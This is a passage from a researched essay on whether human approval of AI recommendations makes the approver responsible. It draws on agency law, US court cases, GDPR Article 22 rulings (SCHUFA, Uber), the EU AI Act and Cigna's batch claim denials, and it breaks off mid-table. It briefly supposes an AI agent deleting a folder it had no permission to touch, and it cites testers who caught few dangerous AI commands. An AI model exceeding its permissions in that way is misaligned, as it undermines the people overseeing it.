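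Click Media, the fifth company that Kristensen sued, did have AC Referral as its agent. Their contract allowed text messages and required AC Referral to obey the law. Kristensen argued that this obliged Click Media to check. Ikuta disagreed because texting customers is a common form of marketing, not a red flag.

In a later case, the same appeals court did see red flags. A borrower sued the owner of her student loan over calls from debt collectors. The owner's audits had found collectors calling numbers without borrowers' consent, yet it kept accepting the money they collected. The majority held that a jury could find ratification because the owner either knew about unlawful calls or was wilfully ignorant of them. According to *A Radical Change to Ratification*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, the dissenting judge thought this came close to strict liability, meaning liability without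 fault.

The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve, with full knowledge of all relevant events. Under that wording, it is hard to see how anyone could ratify something by choosing not to look into it.

A claims reviewer who has time to open the file but confirms the denial unread resembles the buyer of the chandelier. A reviewer who reads an AI-written summary, with no sign that it omits the patient's latest test result, resembles the owner who never saw the hidden page. The exception therefore separates two kinds of ignorance, much as the idea of culpable ignorance does. It fits less well when the reviewer has 1.2 seconds for each case, because the reviewer knows that they lack the facts but somebody else chose to have them decide that way.

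### Free to refuse, and all or nothing

Ratification also requires a free choice. DeMott describes it as an uncoerced expression of the principal's will. The principal must also have the legal capacity to ratify, which a young child lacks.

Pressure can also limit the legal effect of an acceptance. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, an agent lends a principal's money to someone without permission. The borrower becomes insolvent, and the principal files a claim in the bankruptcy. Filing the claim treats the loan as valid, but the principal did it only to avoid a larger loss, so the agent is still liable for making it.

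The principal must also consent to the particular act, as a 2008 Colorado case illustrates. A lawyer settled a client's claim over a car accident for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. A state bar fund that protects lawyers' clients then paid the client $25,000. The other driver's insurer argued that by keeping this money, the client had ratified the settlement. The court would not draw that conclusion without more facts, because nothing the client had signed mentioned approving the settlement.

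An approval click can be just as ambiguous, and the Colorado case suggests asking what the approver had reason to think they were accepting.

Finally, the principal has to ratify the whole act. The owner of the company can't keep the low rent and reject the two-year term, because the dealer never agreed to that bargain. If the assistant lied to the dealer to get the low rent, an owner who ratifies the lease also takes on the legal consequences of the lie. The owner must also ratify in time. In the United States, the dealer can withdraw at any point before ratification, and the owner can no longer ratify once events have made it unfair to the dealer. English law does not give the dealer this right to withdraw.

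### Silence and kept benefits

The owner might learn about the lease and say nothing. DeMott holds that silence alone does not show consent, even when the principal knows all the material facts. Silence can show consent if earlier dealings between the two businesses would lead the dealer to take it as a yes. Keeping the benefit can also be enough. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), a person tacitly ratifies an obligation by accepting its benefit while knowing that somebody else took it on for them. A company that knows about the lease and uses the photocopier every day has little basis for objecting. But keeping a benefit is weaker evidence of consent if the person had a separate right to it.

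Principals also can't stay silent to see how a deal turns out. *Agency* (2019), another model jury instruction, from the UNC School of Government in North Carolina, gives a principal in that position a reasonable time after learning the facts to reject the entire agreement. After that, the agreement is binding. The Restatement also protects a third party who relied on an appearance of ratification. If the owner led the dealer to believe that the company had accepted the lease, and the dealer then turned down another customer, a court may stop the company from denying that it accepted.

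Some legal systems set an explicit default for silence. In Germany the dealer can demand an answer, and if the company does not reply within two weeks, the law treats this as a refusal. An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a proposed set of common rules, treated a late reply as ratification, but a later version switched to refusal. Whether an unanswered letter bound the company could therefore depend on which version applied, even if the owner's state of mind was the same.

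Harris (2024), in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, draws on fifteen of the court's cases to explain how silence can be binding. Harris argues that the law attributes the agent's agreement to a principal who knew the material facts and then approved it, tried to take advantage of it, or waited too long to object, so the principal need not have agreed personally. On this view, ratification by silence is a burden that comes with acting through other people, and a court can enforce it without deciding what the principal privately wanted.

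Harris's explanation applies better to an insurer than to its reviewer. An insurer that discovers a wrongful denial and leaves it in place keeps the money it should have spent on the scan, much as the company keeps the photocopier. The reviewer does not act through anyone else and gains only a shorter queue from the denial.

### Where the "approve" button belongs

Most approve buttons appear before the software acts. When Claude Code asks a programmer to approve a command, for instance, it has not yet run the command, so approval resembles authorising an agent in advance. Approval is closer to ratification when the software acts first. For example, a programmer might find that the software has deleted a folder it had no permission to touch, check the result and decide to leave it deleted.

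The midnight list of pending denials is also closer to prior authorisation than to ratification. The insurer has authorised every denial in advance unless a reviewer stops it. A reviewer who says nothing before midnight can't be ratifying the denial letter, because it has not gone out yet.

Ratifying an act requires more knowledge than authorizing it in advance. An employer can tell an assistant to "buy whatever the office needs" without hearing about each purchase, and DeMott notes that such general consent is enough to create authority. To ratify, a person must know the material facts and consent to a specific act. This makes sense because a person who gives general authority accepts some uncertainty and can set limits on it, whereas a person who ratifies has a finished act to examine. A programmer's rule that lets an agent run certain commands without asking is like the employer's general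 instruction.

Clicking an approve button comes before the act, like an instruction, but concerns one particular act, like ratification. The approver can look at the command or the denial before deciding, so it seems reasonable to expect the approver to have the knowledge that ratification requires, if the screen shows the facts.

The Restatement has a similar rule for agents with divided loyalties. Suppose the assistant wants to lease the photocopier from a firm the assistant owns. The owner can consent, but the assistant must act in good faith and disclose every fact that would reasonably affect the owner's judgment, unless the owner already knows it or does not want to know it. The consent must also cover either this lease or a type of deal the owner could expect. The duty to inform therefore falls on whoever makes the proposal. By the same standard, if an insurer tuned its AI to save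 money and did not tell the reviewers, their confirmations would be poor evidence of informed consent.

In a strict legal sense, though, the principal is the insurer, and the reviewer only approves denials on its behalf. Three well-known US cases concern people in formal positions like this, whose approval turned someone else's proposal into an organisation's decision.

### Approving the decision and its basis

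James Praprotnik, an architect for the city of St. Louis, won an appeal in 1980 against a 15-day suspension. His performance reviews then got worse. In 1982 managers transferred him to another agency, where he did clerical work, and in 1983 the agency laid him off. Praprotnik sued the city, claiming that officials had retaliated against him for the appeal. Federal law allows such lawsuits, but a city is liable only for its own policies, not for everything its employees do. The jury found the city liable and cleared the individual officials.

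In *City of St. Louis v. Praprotnik* (1988), the US Supreme Court overturned the appeals court's ruling for the architect. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, said that a subordinate's decision becomes the city's own only if the officials with final authority approve the decision "and the basis for it". Going along with the decision is not enough, and neither is failing to investigate it, especially when it is wrong because of an unstated motive. O'Connor allowed that the result could be different if officials expressly approved a decision written as a policy, or if a series of decisions was so consistent that they must have known about it.

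Suppose a medical director approves a week's denials, unaware that the AI gives lower scores to patients from poor neighbourhoods. By O'Connor's reasoning, the director has approved the denials but has not adopted the bias behind them. If the pattern continued for years and appeared in every quarterly report, it would be much harder to say that the director had merely gone along.

This standard can reward people for not asking questions. A city may be liable if an official learns the real reason for a transfer and approves it, but not if the official signs without asking. Justice William Brennan agreed with the outcome but objected to O'Connor's narrow view of which officials make policy. He warned that cities could use it to avoid liability for most of the officials who actually make policy. O'Connor replied that a city would still be liable for a widespread practice, even an unwritten one.

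*Praprotnik* distinguishes agreeing with an outcome from agreeing with the reasons for it, and an approval log does not. But the case interprets one statute about local governments, so it does not set the rule for insurers.

### The biased supervisor and the innocent manager

US employment lawyers speak of a "cat's paw" case when a biased employee gets an unbiased manager to punish somebody. The name comes from a fable that goes back to Aesop, in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire. The cat burns its paws and the monkey runs off with the chestnuts.

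The US Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) is the leading example. Vincent Staub worked as a technician at the hospital and served in the Army Reserve, which took him away one weekend a month and for two to three weeks of training a year. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented this and asked a colleague to help "get rid of him". Her boss, Michael Korenchuk, called reserve duty a waste of taxpayers' money. In January 2004, Mulally gave Staub a written warning for leaving his work area. Staub said the rule did not exist and that he had not broken it anyway.

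Three months later, Korenchuk told Linda Buck, the head of human resources, that Staub had left his desk without telling a supervisor. Staub said he had left a voicemail. Buck read his personnel file and fired him. When he complained that Mulally had invented the grounds for the warning, Buck did not ask Mulally about it. Nobody claimed that Buck herself was hostile to reservists.

A jury awarded Staub $57,640. An appeals court overturned the award because Buck had not relied blindly on the two supervisors. She had spoken to another colleague and read the file. The court thought this was enough, although it admitted that her investigation "could have been more robust".

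The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends the act to lead to a dismissal or other penalty, and causes that penalty in the legal sense, which requires a reasonably direct connection. Buck's use of her own judgment did not break that connection. An injury can have several legal causes, so both her decision and the supervisors' reports could be causes of the dismissal. Her decision also didn't replace the reports as the cause, because a later event does so only if it was independent and unforeseeable. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the jury's instructions had been close enough to this rule to avoid a new trial.

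Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, pointed out an odd consequence of the hospital's position. An employer could isolate a personnel officer from the supervisors, give that officer the power to dismiss people and ask them to read the file first. The employer would then not be liable for whatever the supervisors had put in the file. An insurer that places a reviewer between its AI and its patients could hope for the same protection.

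### When a second look is independent

The hospital also argued that an employer should escape liability if the decision-maker investigates the employee's complaint and rejects it. The majority refused to adopt this as a fixed rule. The employer is not liable if the investigation leads to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased report. But the report may remain a cause if the investigator takes it into account without establishing that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from the supervisor's recommendation.

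Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed that Staub's case should go on but wanted a different rule. If an officer merely rubber-stamps a recommendation, or is warned of possible bias and does not look into it, Alito would treat the employer as having delegated the decision to whoever made the recommendation. But if the officer investigates reasonably after such a warning and finds too little evidence to dispute the report's accuracy, Alito thought that the officer had made the decision and that the employer should not be liable for the supervisor's motive. He compared this officer to a judge who relies on a witness's testimony but still decides the case.

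The majority answered that a mere witness plays no part in the events on trial, while the supervisor and the personnel officer both acted for the employer Staub was suing. An investigator who relies on the biased supervisor for the facts has delegated the fact-finding to that supervisor.

On Alito's test, an insurer whose reviewers confirm every AI recommendation has in effect delegated the decisions to its software. The majority's point about facts applies even to conscientious reviewers. A reviewer who checks a recommended denial against the AI's summary of the doctor's letter, without reading the letter itself, has not checked it independently, however long they spend.

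The majority's test is harder to apply when the evidence supports more than one answer. The 50 analysts whose agent backed a method picked by coin flip could defend the method they chose, but most could presumably have defended the other too. A choice can be justifiable apart from the recommendation even if the person would not have made it without the recommendation.

The rule in *Staub* is harder to apply to AI than its reasoning. The rule requires a person who wanted the employee punished for a forbidden reason. An AI that learned from old records to recommend more denials for one group of patients may have no such person behind it. If a manager had adjusted the system to refuse those patients, that manager would be in Mulally's position. Otherwise, a patient would need a law that doesn't depend on intent.

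### Directors who did not read the agreement

Buck was not biased herself, and the lawsuit was against her employer. But the directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, were personally liable for how they had approved a proposal.

In September 1980 the company's chairman, Jerome Van Gorkom, offered to sell it to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, or about $690 million. Van Gorkom had chosen the price by working out what a buyer could finance, not what the company was worth. Pritzker wanted an answer within three days. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for the next day without telling most of the directors what it was about.

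Van Gorkom spoke for 20 minutes and did not reveal that the price had been his own idea. The draft agreement arrived too late for anyone to study it. The chief financial officer said that $55 was within the fair price range, but at the beginning of it. A lawyer warned the directors that shareholders might sue if they turned the offer down. They approved the offer after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera season, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

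The directors were experienced. Of the five outside directors, four ran corporations and one was a former business school dean. They knew Trans Union well, and the price was about 48% above the previous day's market price. Even so, Justice Horsey (1985) wrote for a majority of Delaware's Supreme Court in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* that the approval "was not the product of an informed business judgment".

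Under the business judgment rule, courts normally don't second-guess what directors decide. To be protected by the rule, directors must first inform themselves of "all material information reasonably available to them", according to a judgment quoted in *Delaware’s Business Judgment Rule*. *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule* stresses that the directors in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* had relied solely on Van Gorkom's account of the deal, and describes their fault as gross negligence.

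The board had a chance to repair the mistake in October, when Van Gorkom asked it to approve changes to the agreement, but the directors approved them without seeing them. The written changes differed considerably from his description and made it harder for Trans Union to find a better offer. The court held that the board's later efforts did not cure the original approval. A second approval adds little if the approver again relies on the same person's account.

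Ignorance counted against liability in *Praprotnik* and in favor of it in *Van Gorkom* because the two courts were answering different questions. O'Connor asked whether the subordinates' decision was also the city's policy, and the city avoided liability partly because its top officials had not approved the reasons for the layoff. Horsey asked whether the directors had done their own job properly, and they were liable because they had not found out enough. A reviewer who confirms an AI's denial without reading it may likewise not have adopted the AI's reasoning, but has still failed to review the denial.

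The information "reasonably available" to a reviewer would depend on the reviewer's working conditions. The directors could have asked for the agreement, questioned the price or refused to vote that day. A reviewer with four minutes for each claim has time to open the file but not to call the patient's doctor. A board's standard of care would be unfair to this reviewer, but not to the executives who set that limit.

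### When the agent is a program

These cases all involve human agents. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons that requires the agent's consent. A program is not a legal person and can't consent, so the programmer who leaves the folder deleted does not ratify the deletion in the legal sense. A business that uses an AI system to place orders still needs to know which orders bind it.

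The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), offers an answer that does not require the system to be an agent. Countries can choose whether to enact the model law. According to the UN Information Service (2024), it covers contracts made with AI and contracts between machines. According to an UNCITRAL working paper, lawyers were worried because it can be difficult to explain what an autonomous system did, or to trace the result to any party's will.

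Article 7 of the text that UNCITRAL adopted mostly avoids the need to trace where a system's action came from. The parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action it was. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. That person can't avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

Suppose a hotel tells its purchasing software to order 100 chairs, but the software orders 1,000. If a human assistant without authority had placed the order, and the supplier had no reason to think the assistant had authority, the hotel could refuse or ratify it. Article 7 instead treats the order as the hotel's as soon as the software places it, even if nobody at the hotel has seen it. The hotel may still not have to pay for every chair, because Article 7 leaves other rules on the legal consequences in place, and Article 8 deals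 separately with unexpected actions.

Under such a law, a company can't disown an order just because nobody pressed "approve". But the parties could make approval a legal requirement by agreeing, for instance, that orders above $10,000 count only after a named employee confirms them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for such contracts, written for the European Law Institute, whose governing bodies have not yet approved it. In 2025 the institute adopted separate rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers.

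The older rules still suggest how to treat someone who accepts an AI's mistake afterwards. If the hotel keeps all 1,000 chairs because it likes them, it has little reason to complain to the software company. If it keeps them only because sending them back would cost more, it is limiting its loss, like the principal who files a claim in the borrower's bankruptcy, and has not thereby forgiven whoever caused the loss.

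Article 7 applies between the parties to a contract and does not determine whether an employee was careless or whether anyone deserves blame. The hotel may owe money for chairs that nobody there wanted, even if its staff chose the software carefully and gave it clear instructions. Putting that cost on the hotel makes sense in contract law because the supplier could not have known about the error. Blaming the purchasing manager would require more, such as evidence that the manager had seen the software make the same mistake before and let it keep ordering.

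## When the law counts human review as real

When a computer refuses someone a loan, a job or a scan, that person may object that no human decided their case. EU law has restricted such automated decisions since the 1990s. To apply it, courts and regulators have had to work out how much a person must do before an automated decision becomes a human one.

### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene,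 give their point of view and contest the decision.

European regulators still count a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies the computer's output without any real influence on the result. An insurer could not, for example, have an employee press "confirm" on every denial and then say that its decisions were only partly automated. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the regulators' test. A company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

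Under this test, whether the insurer pre-ticks the "deny" box matters little. A reviewer who studies the file and then confirms a pre-ticked denial has taken a real part in the decision, while one who copies the AI's recommendation into an empty box has not. The midnight list is riskier for the insurer than either kind of box, because a denial can go out without anyone opening the claim.

### When the score is the decision

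SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman called OQ in the court papers was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and, in broad terms, how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

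This left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation. The German court that heard her case pointed out that SCHUFA would not have to explain the decision, because the lender had made it, and that the lender could not explain the score, because SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, ruled that calculating the score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' concern that companies could circumvent Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person does not object. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions, and the German court seriously doubted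 that German law provided one.

The CJEU was deciding how far the score determined what happened to OQ, so it did not need to settle whether the bank's staff had been careless. Following nearly every low score does not prove that they were.

If an insurer bought its recommendations from an outside company and denied almost every claim that the company flagged, each recommendation might count as a decision under the same reasoning. It is less clear whether the ruling covers an insurer's own software, because the gap that worried the judges arose from one company holding the explanation and another sending the refusal.

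### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers whom it accused of fraud, and they sued in the Netherlands, where the company has its European headquarters. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, Uber argued that software made only the first assessment and that two members of a risk team then made the decision. Uber said its internal rules required the team to look at other facts before confirming any fraud. As described, this process was more careful than the one most approvers follow.

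In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that three of the four decisions were solely automated. Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". This overturned the lower court's finding on human review, according to Fountain Court (2023), the barristers' chambers of Jacob Turner, who advised the drivers' lawyer.

The judges wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), from the campaign group that brought the case, quotes their criticism that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. WageIndicator's summary, *April 2023*, adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the reviewers spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account.

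The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court thought it plausible that a human had really intervened. An interview can give a reviewer information that the software lacks, and it gives the driver a chance to answer the accusation, though it doesn't prove that anyone listened.

The judges found only that Uber had failed to show that the Kraków team thought about the other three drivers, not that the team never did. Similarly, the company in the Planet49 case could not show that users had agreed to a pre-ticked box. An insurer with only an approval log would also be unable to show that its reviewers had thought about the recommendations they approved.

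Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a €584,000 penalty against Uber in October 2023 for failing to comply with the ruling.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber a further €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or had low ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

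Uber disputes this and has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

The regulator found no review at all, so the fine is more relevant to passive defaults and does not help to define symbolic review. If nobody opens the midnight list, the insurer's denials look much more like Uber's automatic deactivations than like the decisions in Kraków.

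A lawsuit that followed in September 2026 challenges the way Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. It covers about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that Uber categorically rejects the allegations. If the drivers win, Uber could hardly solve the problem by asking an employee to confirm every fare, because no one could keep up with that many decisions.

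The law may also change. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* describes a European Commission proposal of November 2025 to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions for automated decisions. A company could then fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

### Oversight built into the system

The EU's AI Act regulates human review at an earlier stage, when a company designs and sells a system. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of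 automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name, "in particular" when the system makes recommendations for people to decide on.

Knowing about automation bias may not help much if a reviewer has only four minutes for each claim and no time to check the file. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer, not the provider, sets the quota and decides what happens to a reviewer who refuses too often.

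The EU AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. In an opinion piece, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says who this person is or how to enforce the duty.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border control. If two reviewers each missed 86.4% of bad proposals, as Anthropic's testers did, and did so independently, about 75% would still get past both. Even that limited benefit depends on separate review, because a second reviewer who sees the first one's approval may just follow it.

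None of these duties applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14.

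Even then, the Act may not cover the claims reviewer's software. Its high-risk uses include assessing risk and setting prices for health insurance, but a private insurer could argue that recommending whether to pay a claim is neither.

### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or predict their behaviour. The Act does not specify how long a reviewer must spend or what they must read, but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

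This puts the regulators' idea of a token gesture into law, but the same Act makes automated decisions easier to justify. For most kinds of data, a British company can now make significant decisions without human involvement, as long as it tells people about the decisions and lets them object, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health records, so a British insurer that used patients' files to refuse scans would still have a strong reason to show that its reviewers did more than click to approve the AI's recommendations.

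### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

Cigna's doctors had medical licences and the authority to pay the claims they denied. According to a 2023 ProPublica investigation, software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna would accept for it, and sent the mismatches to a doctor. Former employees said that doctors signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

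Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way. At an average of 1.2 seconds each, that took about 100 hours. At EviCore's pace of four minutes each, it would have taken 20,000 hours. The system saves this time because doctors don't read each file, so an insurer would have little reason to use it if they had to.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software only matches codes and is not AI, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anybody care. The point about timing is fair, although a patient who has already had the test may be left with the bill. But Cigna's description of the software makes the doctor's role harder to explain. If matching two codes settles a claim, nobody needs a medical degree to confirm the result, and a doctor's signature suggests a clinical judgment that nobody made.

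Members of Cigna's health plans sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others go ahead, including the argument that the plans promised a decision by a medical director. At that stage the judge had to assume the members' account was true, so the ruling did not establish that Cigna's doctors had failed to review anything. The argument also depends on the plans' terms, and the United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22 for the members to rely on.

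California has since passed a more specific law, Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It bars AI systems and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional may make that decision. They must be competent in the clinical issues involved and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

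Nobody can do all that in 1.2 seconds, so batch denials on grounds of medical necessity would be very hard to defend under the new law. But California already required a qualified professional to make such denials before it passed Senate Bill 1120. Even when a rule requires doctors to make the decision, they can end up only signing it. The list of things the clinician must consider is more useful, because a patient's lawyer can ask whether the clinician opened the documents.

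### Fewer approvals as the system proves itself

Utah is trying a different approach with Nolla Health's AI system, which prescribes acne treatments to patients who have not seen a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

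At Cigna, a doctor's name was on every denial, however little the doctor had done. In the Utah pilot, the physician checks how well the system works and isn't presented as having decided the 600th prescription. A few careful checks may be more useful for this than thousands of clicks. The risks are also lower than in the insurance example, since a patient with the wrong acne cream can usually stop using it.

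How much the first stage can show depends on how well the physician spots mistakes. If the physician catches every bad prescription and finds none in the first 100, the true error rate is probably below 3%, because at a higher rate there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no errors. If the physician catches only 13.6% of bad prescriptions, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, the same clean record is compatible with an error rate of up to about 22%. A run of 100 approvals is therefore reassuring only if physicians do much better than the testers did, which they probably will when checking a short list of creams.

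### What the rules measure

| Rule | Authority to refuse | Competence | Time | Actual refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, as regulators apply it | Required | Required | No minimum, but the reviewer should consider all relevant data | No minimum, but a reviewer with no influence on results doesn't count |
| UK Act of 2025 | Part of what "meaningful" could mean | Part of what "meaningful" could mean | No minimum | No minimum, but the role of profiling matters |
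| Article 14 of the AI Act | Required | Required | No minimum | No minimum |
| California's Senate Bill 1120 | Only a clinician may deny | A licence and knowledge of the clinical issue | No minimum, but the clinician must consider the patient's history | No minimum |

Authority and competence, both of which Cigna's doctors had, are the easiest requirements to check because they appear in job descriptions and professional registers. They are also the easiest to meet without changing how anyone works.

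None of the four rules sets a minimum review time. A fixed minimum would be too long for a simple claim and too short for a complicated one, and a reviewer could let the time pass without reading anything. Review time is more useful as evidence. A record of 1.2 seconds per case rules out a proper review, although a record of four minutes doesn't prove that one took place.

Refusals are even harder to regulate. If the law required reviewers to reject 5% of proposals, they would reject good ones to meet the quota. The Dutch regulator came closest to a workable standard in a draft it published for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the draft said reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must use that authority when warranted. To check whether reviewers overrule the algorithm when they should, a regulator would have to know which proposals were wrong.

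### Does a weak review do more harm than none?

The Article 22 rights to human intervention and to contest a decision apply only when the decision is solely automated. If an insurer adds a reviewer who does just enough to count as human involvement, its patients lose those rights and get a refusal in a doctor's name. The insurer therefore has a reason to look for the cheapest review the law will accept.

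Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes a broader version of this objection. It argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require, so the policies legitimise faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that the proposed oversight works, before using it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, similarly objects that the AI Act relies on oversight when "there is no evidence that it actually works". That is too strong, since Anthropic's testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven, though lawmakers presumably wanted a higher rate.

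The usual reply is that weak review would continue even if the law stopped testing for it. Companies could still put an employee's name on a decision, and courts would have no reason to find out what the employee had done. The Amsterdam court did ask what Uber's employees had done, and Uber lost because it had no good answer. A strict test also gives companies a reason to allow reviewers more time and keep better records. Lawmakers could keep such a test and also require evidence that the system works, as Green proposes.

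The reply depends on somebody enforcing the test. The French drivers complained to their regulator in 2020, the resulting fine came in 2026, and Uber's appeal is still pending. Most people who receive a refusal never learn how long the reviewer spent on it. The rule in the Uber case helps them by making the company prove that the review was real, but they first have to suspect that it wasn't.

Better enforcement would still miss people like the 50 analysts in the coin-flip trial. They were competent and free to reject the agent's advice, and they had the data and about an hour to work. Their decisions would probably pass every test in the table, even though a coin flip had settled most of them.

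## How to present recommendations so that approval carries responsibility

An insurer can give a reviewer a real decision to make, but it can't make the reviewer responsible for a denial just by putting the reviewer's name on it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. Three of them are also conditions for moral responsibility, so the four are a useful test of ways to present a recommendation.

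### Four conditions

An overseer has causal power if they can make a relevant difference. A "pay" button that works gives the reviewer this power. If the software later reinstates every denial the reviewer overturns, the button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Epistemic access resembles the knowledge condition and includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong and how to prevent it. Self-control means being able to choose any available course of action and follow through on it. People can lose it when they are exhausted or when a job is too dull for anyone to keep their mind on. An overseer with fitting intentions wants to do the job properly. A bonus for every denial might discourage this.

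On this account, a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and effective if they also have fitting intentions. A reviewer who refuses valid claims out of spite is therefore fully responsible for the refusals but does not protect patients. The conditions come in degrees, and the reviewer needs more of each when more is at stake.

Approvers need more than facts on a screen to have epistemic access. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The treatment worked equally well for both groups, but the physicians trusted the classification and did not use the available evidence to overrule it. In a second experiment, the treatment did not work, and the physicians failed to notice.

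### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An insurer could ask reviewers for their own view of a claim before showing them the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues explain that a judge who first sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the evidence that fits it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

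Asking first also improves the record. If a reviewer enters "pay", sees the recommendation and switches to "deny", the insurer can tell that the AI changed the decision. If the reviewer enters "deny" before seeing the same recommendation, the insurer has evidence that the reviewer agreed independently, which a confirmed default can't provide.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether making people think first reduces overreliance, which means agreeing with an AI when it is wrong. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

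| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Three thinking-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
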